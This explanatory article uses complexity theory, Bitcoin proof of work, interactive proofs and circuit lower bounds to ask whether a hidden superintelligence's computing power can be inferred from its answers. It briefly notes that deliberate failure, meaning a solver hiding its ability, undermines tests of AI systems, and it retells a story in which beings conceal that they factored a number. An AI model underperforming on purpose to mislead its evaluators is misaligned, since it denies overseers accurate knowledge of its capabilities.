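# Can a superintelligence's computing power be inferred from its answers?

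## What an answer depends on

A superintelligence is a so far hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that far outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking. Whether someone could work out its computing power only by giving it problems and reading its answers is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. This is hard to do because a correct answer to a hard problem may come from a very fast machine or from a modest one with a clever method, and the answer reads the same in both cases.

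### A test with prime factors

One example comes from research on psychedelic drugs. Some people who take N,N-dimethyltryptamine (DMT), a short-acting hallucinogen, report meeting intelligent beings. In *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (2006), the computer scientist Marko Rodriguez proposed a test of whether these beings exist independently of the people who meet them. The subject memorises the product of two primes (whole numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves), takes the drug, asks the beings for one of the primes, and checks the reply by division afterwards. One of his examples is 23,467, which is 31 × 757.

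Rodriguez wanted a number that an ordinary person could not factor unaided, which was enough for his purpose but makes a weak test of computing power. Anyone with a pencil who tries the primes in order from 2 reaches the factor 31 on the eleventh attempt, and Rodriguez notes that computers factor numbers of this length in a fraction of a second. Even on the question he cared about, a success could mean either that the beings are real or that the drug has improved the subject's own arithmetic.

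In *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, the essayist and independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated what it would take, and cost, to convince other people by having a subject on DMT ask an entity to factor a large number. The number would have about 800 digits, or 400 if the subject had to memorize a 200-digit factor and report it afterward. Both sizes are well beyond the public factoring record, which Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026) puts at 896 bits, or 270 digits. Branwen budgets $240 for thirty hours of memory training at $8 an hour, and $130 for nineteen doses. Three or four of the doses might lead to a meeting with an entity, and the subject would be lucid enough to ask the question in perhaps one of those meetings. A single question would therefore cost $370, and a few attempts would cost under $1,000 in 2015 dollars.

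Branwen also rules out the obvious source of hard-to-factor numbers, the RSA challenge numbers. RSA Laboratories began publishing these products of two primes in 1991. If a subject came back with the factors of one, Branwen argues, people would sensibly conclude that someone had stolen them or hacked a computer. He wants the number to come from a procedure that outsiders can check, so that nobody can suspect the experimenter of already knowing the factors.

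Suppose the experiment works, and the subject wakes with a 200-digit prime that divides the 400-digit number exactly. A lucky guess is out of the question, since there are roughly 2 × 10^197 primes of that length. Something has produced a factor that no publicly known machine could have found with any publicly known method. But we can't infer its computing power from the factor, because the same 200 digits could come from an enormous computer running the same factoring method as everyone else, or from something no faster than a laptop using a method that human mathematicians have missed.

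A correct answer can prove that someone solved a problem without revealing how. In *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago*, a post on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised a company that claimed to have broken RSA encryption to factor a challenge number that nobody had yet factored. People would then believe the company, and it could keep its technique secret. Without knowing the technique, an outsider could not tell from the factors what hardware the company owned.

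### Capacity and ability

The *observer* sets the problems and sees only the answers and how long they take. The *solver* is the mind or machine being tested. A *probe* is a problem the observer sets to learn about the solver, usually one of a series of increasing difficulty. The solver's *method* is the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to reach an answer. A method's *operation count* is the number of elementary operations, such as single additions or comparisons, it needs for a problem of a given size.

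*Computing capacity* means the solver's physical resources, and the question "how powerful is it?" treats at least three of them as one. The first is the total number of operations per second across all the hardware. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) describes how a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number. The work would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years, but the team finished in a few months by spreading it over tens of thousands of machines. They could do this because most of the work in factoring splits into pieces that can be done at the same time. Someone who knew the method but otherwise saw only the factors and the date could have learned something about the total, but almost nothing about the speed of any one machine.

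Sequential speed is a separate resource from total computing rate. If every step needs the result of the previous one, ten thousand machines finish no sooner than one, and the elapsed time depends on how fast a single chain of operations can run. A solver could therefore have a huge total rate but run each chain at an ordinary speed.

Memory can also replace computation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes the extreme case, a table that lists every possible course a conversation could take, with the next reply for each. A machine with this table could carry on any conversation of limited length with almost no computation. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but small lookup tables are common. The factors of RSA-100, the smallest of the RSA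 challenge numbers, have been public since April 1991, and a solver that has stored them needs about a hundred digits of memory and no arithmetic.

*Ability* is what the solver can get done, whether through fast hardware, a good method, a stored answer or help from someone else. Probes test ability, and the observer has to infer capacity, which is one of the things ability depends on.

Some tests of a hidden mind don't measure its computing power. According to The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades*, Donald Hoffman and Andrew Gallimore have proposed asking the beings that DMT users describe which of two colours a computer is showing in a sealed room. Repeated success would be astonishing, but it wouldn't be evidence of computing power, because naming a colour takes almost no computation. Factoring is relevant here because someone had to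 compute the factors.

### Rate, time and cost

How much work is where the method comes in. Suppose the solver runs *r* operations per second and its method costs *c*(*n*) operations on a problem of size *n*. In *t* seconds it can perform at most *r* × *t* operations. So if a correct answer arrives within *t* seconds, then

*r* × *t* ≥ *c*(*n*), or equivalently *r* ≥ *c*(*n*) / *t*.

This inequality assumes that the solver started when the probe arrived and had no part of the answer stored. The observer chose *n* and can measure *t* with a clock. That leaves two unknowns: the rate *r*, which the observer wants to find, and *c*(*n*), which depends on the solver's method, which the observer cannot see.

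An estimate of the solver's speed can depend heavily on the assumed *c*(*n*), as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million shows. A program that adds the numbers one at a time in a loop performs about a million additions. Pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on gives half a million pairs that each add up to 1,000,001. In general, the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both methods give 500,000,500,000. If the answer comes back within a second, an observer who assumes the solver used the loop concludes that it runs at least a million operations per second, while one who assumes it used the formula can conclude only that it runs at least three.

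Making the probe bigger does not help, because it makes the problem much harder only for the loop. To sum the numbers up to a trillion, the loop needs a trillion additions, while the formula still needs three operations, on somewhat longer numbers. An observer who assumes the machine used the loop will infer that it is a million times faster than they inferred before, and will be wrong by a correspondingly larger factor.

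In one version of Rodriguez's experiment, the subject gives the beings a number on one visit and collects its factors on the next. Rodriguez considered whether a long enough number could show that time had passed in the beings' world. He doubted it, because people keep discovering new algorithms, and it is difficult to say anything about how long the beings took without knowing which algorithm they used.

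### Success and failure

A correct answer gives the observer a lower bound on the solver's resources, which must have been enough to carry out its method, whatever that was, in the time available. One success is enough to establish this bound. Rodriguez says the same of his own test, in which a single positive result would be conclusive however many failures came before it.

The question must be hard to answer correctly by guessing. Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits* (2007) reports that James Kent, a sceptic about the beings, tried the experiment with 23,788 and got a vision of a squirting cake on a rotating lotus. Because the number is even, "2" would have been a correct factor, but it is too easy to guess to be evidence of computing power.

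A failed test doesn't set an upper limit on the beings' computing power. Rodriguez says his test could fail even if the beings were real and clever, because the subject may be too intoxicated to ask, the message may not get across, or the beings may not use our numbers. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* adds that reciting 200 digits on DMT is hard, and suggests looking for hard problems that are quicker to state and remember. Repeating the test helps only to a degree, since Branwen calculates that ten questions with no reply are still compatible with beings who would answer as often as 28 per cent of the time.

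The solver may also simply decline. Slate Star Codex's *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (2015), a short story by Scott Alexander built on Rodriguez's proposal, has a man beg a cactus person and a big green bat to factor RSA-100. They offer him spiritual advice instead. After he has gone they compare notes, and it turns out that both had worked out the factors. (Deliberate failure is a serious problem for tests of AI systems, and a later section takes it up.)

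Even an honest and complete failure to answer does not by itself put an upper limit on the solver's computing power. A gigantic computer that adds numbers one at a time will fail on a long enough sum, even if a schoolchild could work it out with a formula. To infer a limit from the failure, the observer must assume that the solver understood the probe, tried its hardest, and used a method at least as good as the one in the observer's calculation.

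### How costs grow

Because the inequality has two unknowns, an observer will look for problems where the method seems to matter less, or at least where the computation required rises so steeply that hardware must eventually make a difference. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is *polynomial* if the number of operations stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and *exponential* if it grows like 2^*n*, doubling each time *n* rises by one. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 operations and 2^*n* is about 10^30. A machine that does a billion operations per second would finish the first in ten microseconds and the second in about 40 trillion years.

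The more steeply a method's running time grows with problem size, the less a faster machine increases the size it can handle. With a method that takes *n*² steps on a problem of size *n*, doubling the speed lets the solver handle problems about 41 per cent larger in the same time. With a method that takes 2^*n* steps, doubling the speed adds one to the largest *n* within reach, and a machine a thousand times faster adds about ten. A series of probes could therefore detect each doubling of speed across a vast range of hardware, provided that the solver is using a 2^*n* method.

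The labels "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the number of steps grows as the problem size *n* increases without limit, but any problem an observer sets has a definite size. Aaronson warns that a method taking 1.00000001^*n* steps would in practice be much faster than one taking *n*^10000, though the first is exponential and the second polynomial.

A good probe also needs an answer that the observer, who is presumably much weaker than the solver, can check. Factoring meets this requirement because anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, and the school method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps. Problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time make up the class called NP, which also includes suitably generalised forms of Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles. The class P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. Every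 problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they differ.

So NP looks like the natural place to find probes, since it offers problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, the running time of the fastest published methods for factoring on ordinary computers grows faster than any polynomial, but nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method is impossible, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle the question. In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found such a method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them partly to a comment on Aaronson's blog, which he later struck through. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили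 во взломе RSA* (2026) noted at the time that neither company had published such a method. The rumours may well be wrong. But if either company had posted the factors of a 617-digit challenge number that month, outsiders could not have told from the factors whether they came from a new algorithm or an improbable amount of hardware.

How much an observer can learn depends on what can be said about *c*(*n*), and there are three views on that. The first is that hard problems measure computing power, because the computation that the best known method needs for a well-studied problem is a fair guide to how much the solver used. The second is that answers reveal only the combined effect of hardware and method, since a solver with a better method can give the same answers in the same time on a slower machine. The third accepts this for most problems but holds that an observer can build special problems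 that no method could solve with much less computation than the known one, so a correct answer in a given time sets a minimum for the solver's computing power.

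## The case that hard problems measure computing power

Thousands of skilled people have spent decades looking for faster ways to solve some problems, often with a lot of money at stake, but the best known methods have hardly improved. If a solver answers such a problem, it seems more likely that it did roughly the work the best known method requires than that it found a faster one. On the first view, that is enough for a fair estimate of its speed.

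This view only requires the gap between the best known method and the best possible one to be small compared with the hardware differences the observer cares about. An error of a factor of two hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the solver is a laptop or a data centre.

### Computation as postage

To reduce junk email, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a mail program should accept a message only if it came with the answer to a problem that took the sender some computing time. Ten seconds of computing per message would not bother someone writing to a friend, but someone sending a million advertisements would need about 116 days on one computer. Such an answer is called a *proof of work* because it is evidence that somebody did a certain amount of computation.

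Dwork and Naor wanted a function that takes moderate effort to compute and very little to check. They also wanted computing it for many inputs to take about as much work per input as computing it once. One of their candidates is finding a square root modulo a large prime *p*, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. Checking a root takes one multiplication, while no known method finds one in fewer than about log *p* multiplications, or roughly a thousand for the 1,024-bit prime they suggest. Another candidate requires matching *k* bits by trial and error, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so adding one to *k* doubles the work.

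"Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" proposed making email senders compute a moderately hard function for each message. It did not prove that senders must do this work, and it noted that there was virtually no complexity theory of such functions. This was tolerable for email. If someone found a method that took less computation and sold bulk mailings below the official price, either few people would hear of it and the damage would be slight, or it would become public and the authorities could change the function. Someone measuring a hidden solver has no such safeguard, because the solver has no need to advertise its method. The estimate of its computing power could therefore stay wrong indefinitely.

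### The Bitcoin network

About every two weeks, the software that runs the digital currency Bitcoin infers computing power from answers. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record. To win, a miner must find an input for which a particular hash function gives an output below a set target. A *hash function* is a public function that is easy to compute, but no known method of finding an input that gives a desired output is much faster than trial and error. Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* that if the output must begin with *n* zero bits, finding a suitable input takes 2^*n* hashes on average, and checking it takes one.

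Bitcoin expresses the target as a number called the difficulty. At difficulty 1 a miner needs about 2^32 hashes, or 4.3 billion, to find a block on average, and the expected number rises in proportion to the difficulty. So

hashes per second ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / average seconds per block.

At a difficulty of 10^14 and 600 seconds a block, the Bitcoin network computes about 7 × 10^20 hashes a second. The difficulty first passed that level in November 2024, when TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Dips as Difficulty Tops 100 Trillion for First Time* (2024) put it at 101 trillion. The formula then gives 7.23 × 10^20 hashes a second, against a reported average of 7.28 × 10^20 over the previous two weeks. This agreement checks little more than the arithmetic, because nobody meters every machine and published hash rates also come from counting blocks.

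A single Bitcoin block is poor evidence of computing power because each hash succeeds only by chance, so a winner may turn up after ten seconds or after an hour. The software therefore times 2,016 blocks together, which reduces the error from luck to about 2 per cent. It then resets the difficulty so that blocks again take about ten minutes on average, whatever the total computing power, as TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Drops 3.2% Boosting Hashprice to $56/PH/s* (2025) describes. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) records a rise in difficulty from 134.82 to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. Blocks had evidently been arriving about every 558 seconds, and the new difficulty corresponds to about 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second.

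The formula gives only the network's total hash rate. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reports that this rate had climbed back above 10^21 hashes a second in October, although the hash rate of publicly listed mining companies had fallen by 23 per cent as they moved into AI work. Smaller operators may have bought some of their old machines. Someone who saw only the blocks could not detect any of this. The total also measures only one operation. Specialised mining chips compute this hash and do nothing else, so 10^21 hashes a second doesn't show that the network could factor large numbers or train a language model.

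To infer hardware from the number of hashes, the observer also has to know how much computation each hash takes, and miners have found ways to reduce it. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes one that saves about a fifth of the work. Bitcoin's hash function reads a block's header in two chunks, and each chunk needs some preparation before the main mixing of bits. A miner can construct several candidate headers that have different first chunks but the same second chunk, then prepare the second chunk once for all of them. This preparation is about a quarter of the work in each attempt. If *n* candidates share it, the saving is 25 per cent × (1 − 1/*n*), which is 12.5 per cent for two candidates, 20 per cent for five, and never more than 25 per cent.

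Suppose every miner uses AsicBoost with groups of five, which reduces the work per hash to 0.8 times what it was before. The observer still counts the hashes correctly, but an observer who doesn't know about the change will infer 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the hardware that exists. At a difficulty of 10^14, they would infer enough hardware to compute 7.2 × 10^20 hashes a second without AsicBoost, when the real machines could manage only 5.7 × 10^20.

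Before AsicBoost, *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) had already shown how to reduce the work per attempt from 3.0 runs of the hash function's core step to about 1.89. An observer who missed that improvement would overestimate the hardware by 59 per cent. Even if the two improvements multiply in full, an observer who missed both would be wrong by only about a factor of two, which is small compared with the rise in Bitcoin's difficulty from 1 to more than 10^14 over its lifetime.

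This is probably the best evidence for the first view. Anyone who found a cheaper way to mine could profit immediately. The 2013 paper estimated that any further improvement would save miners tens of thousands of dollars a day, when the network was far smaller than it is today. Yet the published improvements in method are tiny compared with the growth in hashing.

These are only the published improvements, though. An observer can correct for AsicBoost because it is now ordinary (the glossary of D-Central, a mining vendor, says most modern chips support it), but a miner who kept a much better method secret would look like a miner with more machines. The record also covers only what human miners have found. It makes a drastic shortcut less likely, but how much less likely is harder to say for a superintelligence, which by definition could find things people have missed.

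### Growth curves

By timing a series of probes of increasing size, the observer can see how the solver's time grows. Suppose the solver needs 1 second for a problem of size 1,000, 8 seconds for size 2,000 and 64 seconds for size 4,000. Doubling the size multiplies the time by eight, or 2³, which suggests that the method's operation count grows as *n*³. If the count grew as *n*², the times would have been 1, 4 and 16 seconds.

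The observer can use this to learn something about the solver's method, which was otherwise hidden. If the best known method is also cubic, the solver may well be using it. If the best known method is exponential, the solver is almost certainly using a different one, and the observer should discard any estimate that assumed the best known method.

But the curve can't fix the constant. If the method takes *k* × *n*³ operations and the solver performs *r* operations a second, then the time is

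*t* = (*k* / *r*) × *n*³.

The three measurements give *k*/*r* = 10^−9 but don't determine *k* or *r* separately. A machine that performs 10^9 operations a second, using a method that needs *n*³ operations, takes 1 second at size 1,000. A machine that performs 10^12 operations a second, using a method that needs 1,000 *n*³ operations, takes the same time at that size and every other. More probes of this kind therefore can't distinguish the two machines, although the second has a thousand times the computing power of the first.

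Even estimating the exponent requires assuming that the solver uses the same hardware each time. If a solver with a cubic method doubles its number of machines each time the problem doubles in size, and divides the work perfectly between them, it will finish in 1, 4 and 16 seconds, and its method will look quadratic.

Defenders of the first view can reply that better constants don't usually make a thousandfold difference on well-studied problems. For Bitcoin, the known improvements amount to a factor of about two. This reply seems reasonable when the observer has good grounds for thinking that the solver uses a familiar method. But the curve can't provide those grounds, because a new method could have the same exponent and a much smaller constant.

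### Many questions at once

An observer exchanging text messages with a supposed superhuman AI could also send several hundred complicated questions at once and ask for all the answers within a minute. A person with a search engine could perhaps fake one impressive reply, but not several hundred. The questions have to be unpredictable, and preferably about unpublished material, because otherwise someone might have prepared the answers in advance.

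If there are *m* questions, each requiring *c* operations, and all the correct answers arrive within *T* seconds, then the solver's rate in operations per second is *r* ≥ *m* × *c* / *T*. This measures *throughput* (the total rate), not sequential speed. If a thousand answers arrive in a minute, the observer can learn more by also sending one question alone. If that also takes a minute, the solver is probably working on many questions in parallel. If it takes 60 milliseconds, a single machine answering the questions one after another would be fast enough.

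The calculation goes wrong if the questions share work, which is why Dwork and Naor excluded problems that take less work each when solved in bulk. Their example is finding which numbers on a fixed list add up to a given total. Solving one such problem from scratch seems to take time exponential in the length of the list. But a solver that first processes the list and stores a moderate amount of the result can handle new totals much more efficiently. An observer who assumes that a thousand questions take a thousand times the work of one will then overestimate the solver's speed, perhaps badly. AsicBoost similarly lets several attempts at a block share their preparation. Questions in a batch should therefore have as little in common as possible, although the observer may not know what shared work a clever solver could find.

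### Checking a stronger solver

A weak observer can easily check factors, square roots and hashes, but many hard problems have no short, easily checked answer. Suppose a solver reports how many of the 2^100 possible settings of a hundred switches satisfy a complicated set of rules. The answer is a single number, but the observer can't repeat the count to check it.

Theorists found a way round this in the 1980s, called an *interactive proof*. The observer asks a series of questions, some chosen at random, and each reply commits the solver to something the observer can test. An honest solver can always convince the observer, while a dishonest one gets caught with very high probability, however powerful it is.

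For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, and suppose the observer wants the sum of *g* over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The sum is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. The observer first asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The correct reply is 7*x* + 1. This equals 1 at *x* = 0 and 8 at *x* = 1, which add up to 9.

A solver that claims the total is 10 has to send a false formula, such as 8*x* + 1, whose values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 10. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula is wrong almost everywhere. The observer picks a random number, say *x* = 5, where the false formula gives 41 and the true one gives 36. The solver then has to defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 41, which is also false. The observer does the same with *y* and ends up with a claim about *g* at a single point, which takes only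 a few operations to check.

With a hundred switches, the sum has 2^100 terms, or about 10^30, but there are only a hundred rounds. The formulas are more complicated than straight lines, but the principle is the same. Choosing the random numbers from a large enough range makes the chance of a successful lie negligible.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers an observer can check by an interactive proof in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more, such as working out who wins from a given position in suitably generalised board games. So even a weak observer could, in principle, test a solver on problems far harder than factoring.

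The observer gains confidence that the answer is right but does not learn how many operations went into it. Also, no one has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs more than polynomial time, though few theorists believe that polynomial-time methods exist for all of them.

### Tests that grade intelligence

Several researchers have designed formal tests in which a machine sets problems and scores the answers of a mind whose workings it can't see. *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) describes one with three parts. A problem generator produces an endless sequence of problems, each with some secret data attached, such as the factors of a number. The entity under test sees only the problems and submits answers. A solution checker reads the problem, the secret data and the answer, and awards a score. The entity may try as many answers as it likes before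 asking for the next problem, and its result is its total score after time *T*.

The score depends on time but measures ability rather than capacity. Smith is interested in methods, so his main theorem compares entities on the same hardware. He shows that a program can search through all possible methods, keep using the one that has scored best so far, and in the long run do at least as well as any competitor. This may take very long, because the search time is exponential in the length of the competitor's program. Still, the theorem makes the observer's problem harder. A solver with plenty of computing power can use some of it to look for better methods, so hardware and method aren't independent.

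Smith also compares the raw speed of a 2005 Intel Xeon processor, which he puts at no more than 5.1 × 10^17 bit operations a second, with that of a human brain, which he puts at no more than 4 × 10^17. These are very crude upper bounds, but if they are anywhere near right, the chip and the brain had similar capacity, even though a person would have scored far higher on a broad test of reasoning in 2005.

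He also proves that no single test of this form can be universal. For any test, some entity does as well as possible on it in the long run and as badly as possible on some other test. His proof takes an excellent program and adds an instruction to recognise the other test's problems and answer them wrongly.

Smith leaves the choice of problems open. In work that began in the late 1990s, the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo graded problems by their complexity, so that a rising score would have a definite meaning. In his puzzles, the test-taker has to find the next item in a sequence such as a, d, g, j. He rated their difficulty using a measure devised by Leonid Levin, which is the smallest total, among all programs that could produce the sequence, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A simple rule like "move forward three letters" gives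 a lower total than a more complicated rule.

This is connected to computing power. A solver that knew nothing about sequences could find the rule by trying out programs in a systematic order, which would take around 2^*k* steps for a puzzle of complexity *k*. Each extra point of complexity would double the work, as each extra zero bit does in proof of work. If solvers searched like this, the hardest puzzle they could answer in a fixed time would be a decent measure of their computing power. But people, and machines that have seen similar sequences before, recognise the pattern in a, d, g, j without trying out programs one by one. For them, the tests measure the ability to find patterns.

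Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, apply a related idea to language models and present the result as a test for artificial superintelligence. In the main version, a model sees 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and has to give a formula that reproduces each. A correct formula that captures a real rule can earn full marks. One that just lists the positions of the ones earns at most a tenth, and one that copies out the sequence earns at most a hundredth. The score is

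φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers of those three kinds, and each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the formulas become simpler relative to the sequences.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored only 0.042 out of 1, entirely by listing positions. Several others copied every sequence and got about 0.008. Fifteen of the 28 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave no correct answers and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method, which combines a large store of tiny programs with statistical estimates, appears at the top of the ranking with a perfect 1.000. They conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions often do worse than older ones. In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus said the findings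 fitted what he had been arguing for years.

That conclusion calls for caution. The paper says its own method excels "by design", so the gap between the models and the top score partly reflects that the method's creators also built the scale. The scoring also gives more credit for copying than for a failed attempt to find a rule, so GPT-4o Mini, which copied everything, ranks above GPT-5. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The team attributed this to memory and based the main ranking on binary sequences alone, but that choice may also have excluded some real skill. The paper acknowledges that its complexity estimates depend on how the method divides a sequence into blocks, but argues that this matters little for sequences this short.

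The ranking also fits poorly with what the same kind of system can do elsewhere. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) introduces an interview with Hector Zenil, the senior author, by noting that an amateur had just used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Zenil replied that such systems are no longer pure language models, because they now work with symbolic software. He described SuperARC as a test of two aspects of intelligence, abstraction and prediction. A system can score low on those two and still achieve remarkable results in other areas. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* more broadly criticizes the idea that AI advances along a single line from narrow skill to human level to superintelligence, since a system can be superhuman at some things and far below human level at others.

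SuperARC does not measure computing capacity. The score does not depend on how long a model spends on an answer. The method with the perfect score also does much of its computing beforehand, by running a huge number of small programs and storing their outputs. During the test it can look up short pieces of a sequence and join the results, so a fairly modest machine with a good table could get full marks.

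## The case that answers fix only hardware and method together

Anyone who estimates a solver's speed from the best known method assumes that the solver had nothing much better. Sceptics reject that assumption. They argue that the calculation needs the fewest operations any possible method could use, and that nobody knows this number for almost every natural problem with checkable answers.

Their argument starts from the inequality *r* ≥ *c*(*n*)/*t*, where *c*(*n*) is the operation count of the method the solver actually used. The observer knows only the operation count of the best known method, *b*(*n*). The *unknown gain*, *g* = *b*(*n*)/*c*(*n*), is the factor by which the solver's method is cheaper than that. Putting *b*(*n*)/*g* in place of *c*(*n*) gives

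*r* × *g* ≥ *b*(*n*)/*t*.

The observer can calculate the right-hand side, but it sets a minimum only for the product of hardware and method. Suppose the best known method needs 10^20 operations and the answer arrives in 100 seconds. Then *r* × *g* is at least 10^18. A supercomputer running the best known method at 10^18 operations a second would fit, and so would a laptop doing 10^10 operations a second with a method that needs 100 million times fewer operations.

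To get a minimum for *r* alone, the observer needs a maximum for *g*. That requires a *lower bound* for the problem, a proof that no method can solve it with fewer than a stated number of operations. Lower bounds are much harder to find than methods. One working program is enough to show that a problem takes at most a certain number of operations, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every program that uses fewer, including those nobody has thought of.

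In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Fortnow says that to prove none exists, you would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible weights.

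### Lower bounds for circuits

Theorists often look for lower bounds on the size of *circuits*. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. It handles inputs of one fixed length, and its size is the number of gates, or elementary operations. Any program that runs for *T* steps can be turned into a circuit with not many more than *T* gates, so a problem that needs many gates also needs many steps.

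If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the circuit needs at least *n* − 1 gates, because each gate merges at most two signals into one. To prove a higher bound, theorists use *gate elimination*, which goes back to Claus Schnorr in 1974. They choose an input bit, fix it at 0 or 1, and show that this makes several gates redundant. For example, an AND gate with one input fixed at 0 always outputs 0, so they can delete it and simplify the gates it feeds. If they can always delete at least three gates this way and repeat the step for nearly all *n* inputs, the original circuit must have had at least about 3*n* gates.

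Progress has been slow. According to *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026), Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul reached 2.5*n* in 1977 and Norbert Blum reached 3*n* in 1984. The next improvement took more than thirty years and, as given in *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018), reached (3 + 1/86)*n*, which adds about twelve gates for a 1,000-bit input. Li and Yang then reached 3.1*n*. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (October 2026) cited a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 3.5*n*, and Yianni and Allahyar cite a 3 November revision that raises it to 4*n*, less a small correction.

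So the highest proved minimum is about four gates per input bit, and it is for a function in P, meaning an easy one. The proved minimum is lower for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Yianni and Allahyar raised that minimum from *n* − 1 to about (17/7)*n*, or 2.4 gates per bit, for one way of writing down the conditions. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), no function in NP is known to need even 10*n* gates, and one formal version of gate elimination cannot prove a minimum above 5*n*.

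This is strange because hard functions are so common. There are 2^(2^*n*) yes-or-no functions of *n* bits and far fewer small circuits, so nearly all functions need about 2^*n*/*n* gates, or around 10^298 for 1,000 bits. But this counting argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, and an observer couldn't use a randomly chosen one because writing it down would take 2^*n* bits.

A lower bound of four gates per bit is nearly useless for measuring a fast solver. To prove that a solver had performed 10^18 operations, the observer would have to send a probe of 2.5 × 10^17 bits, or about 31 petabytes. A probe is supposed to be short to state and long to solve, but the observer cannot use a lower bound proportional to input length to prove that a short probe requires a long computation.

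Stronger results exist, but their conditions make them of little use here. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* credits OpenAI with an explicit function that needs more than about 2^√*n* gates in three-layer circuits, but a solver can use more layers. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, report another OpenAI result without that restriction. Its bound grows like *m*√log *m* for inputs of *m* bits, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number of gates per bit. At a million bits, though, √log₂ *m* is only about 4.5, and an unspecified constant multiplies it. The bound also holds only at infinitely many input lengths, not necessarily all, and the problem probably lies well outside NP, so an observer would have trouble checking the answers.

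### Three barriers

Proving that P and NP differ would be the obvious way to get a better minimum for problems with checkable answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted on 3 December 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the question as unsolved. Michael Sipser, who spent years on it in the 1980s, said in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that "There's no road map." Theorists do know of three large families of proof that cannot work.

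Relativization concerns *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer every question of some fixed kind in a single step. Many arguments in complexity theory still work if every machine in them has access to the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. A proof of P ≠ NP that worked with every oracle would also work with the first one, where its conclusion is false. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives this as the standard example of a formal barrier. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that the proof of IP = PSPACE gets past it.

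The natural proofs barrier, found by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich in 1994, affects most attempts to prove circuit lower bounds. A typical proof would identify a property that no function with a small circuit has, then show that the function in question has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof *natural* if most random functions also have the property and a computer can test for it reasonably quickly from a full table of the function's values. This test would distinguish random functions from all functions with small circuits. But modern cryptography relies on pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and which no efficient test can distinguish from random functions. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem needs large circuits.

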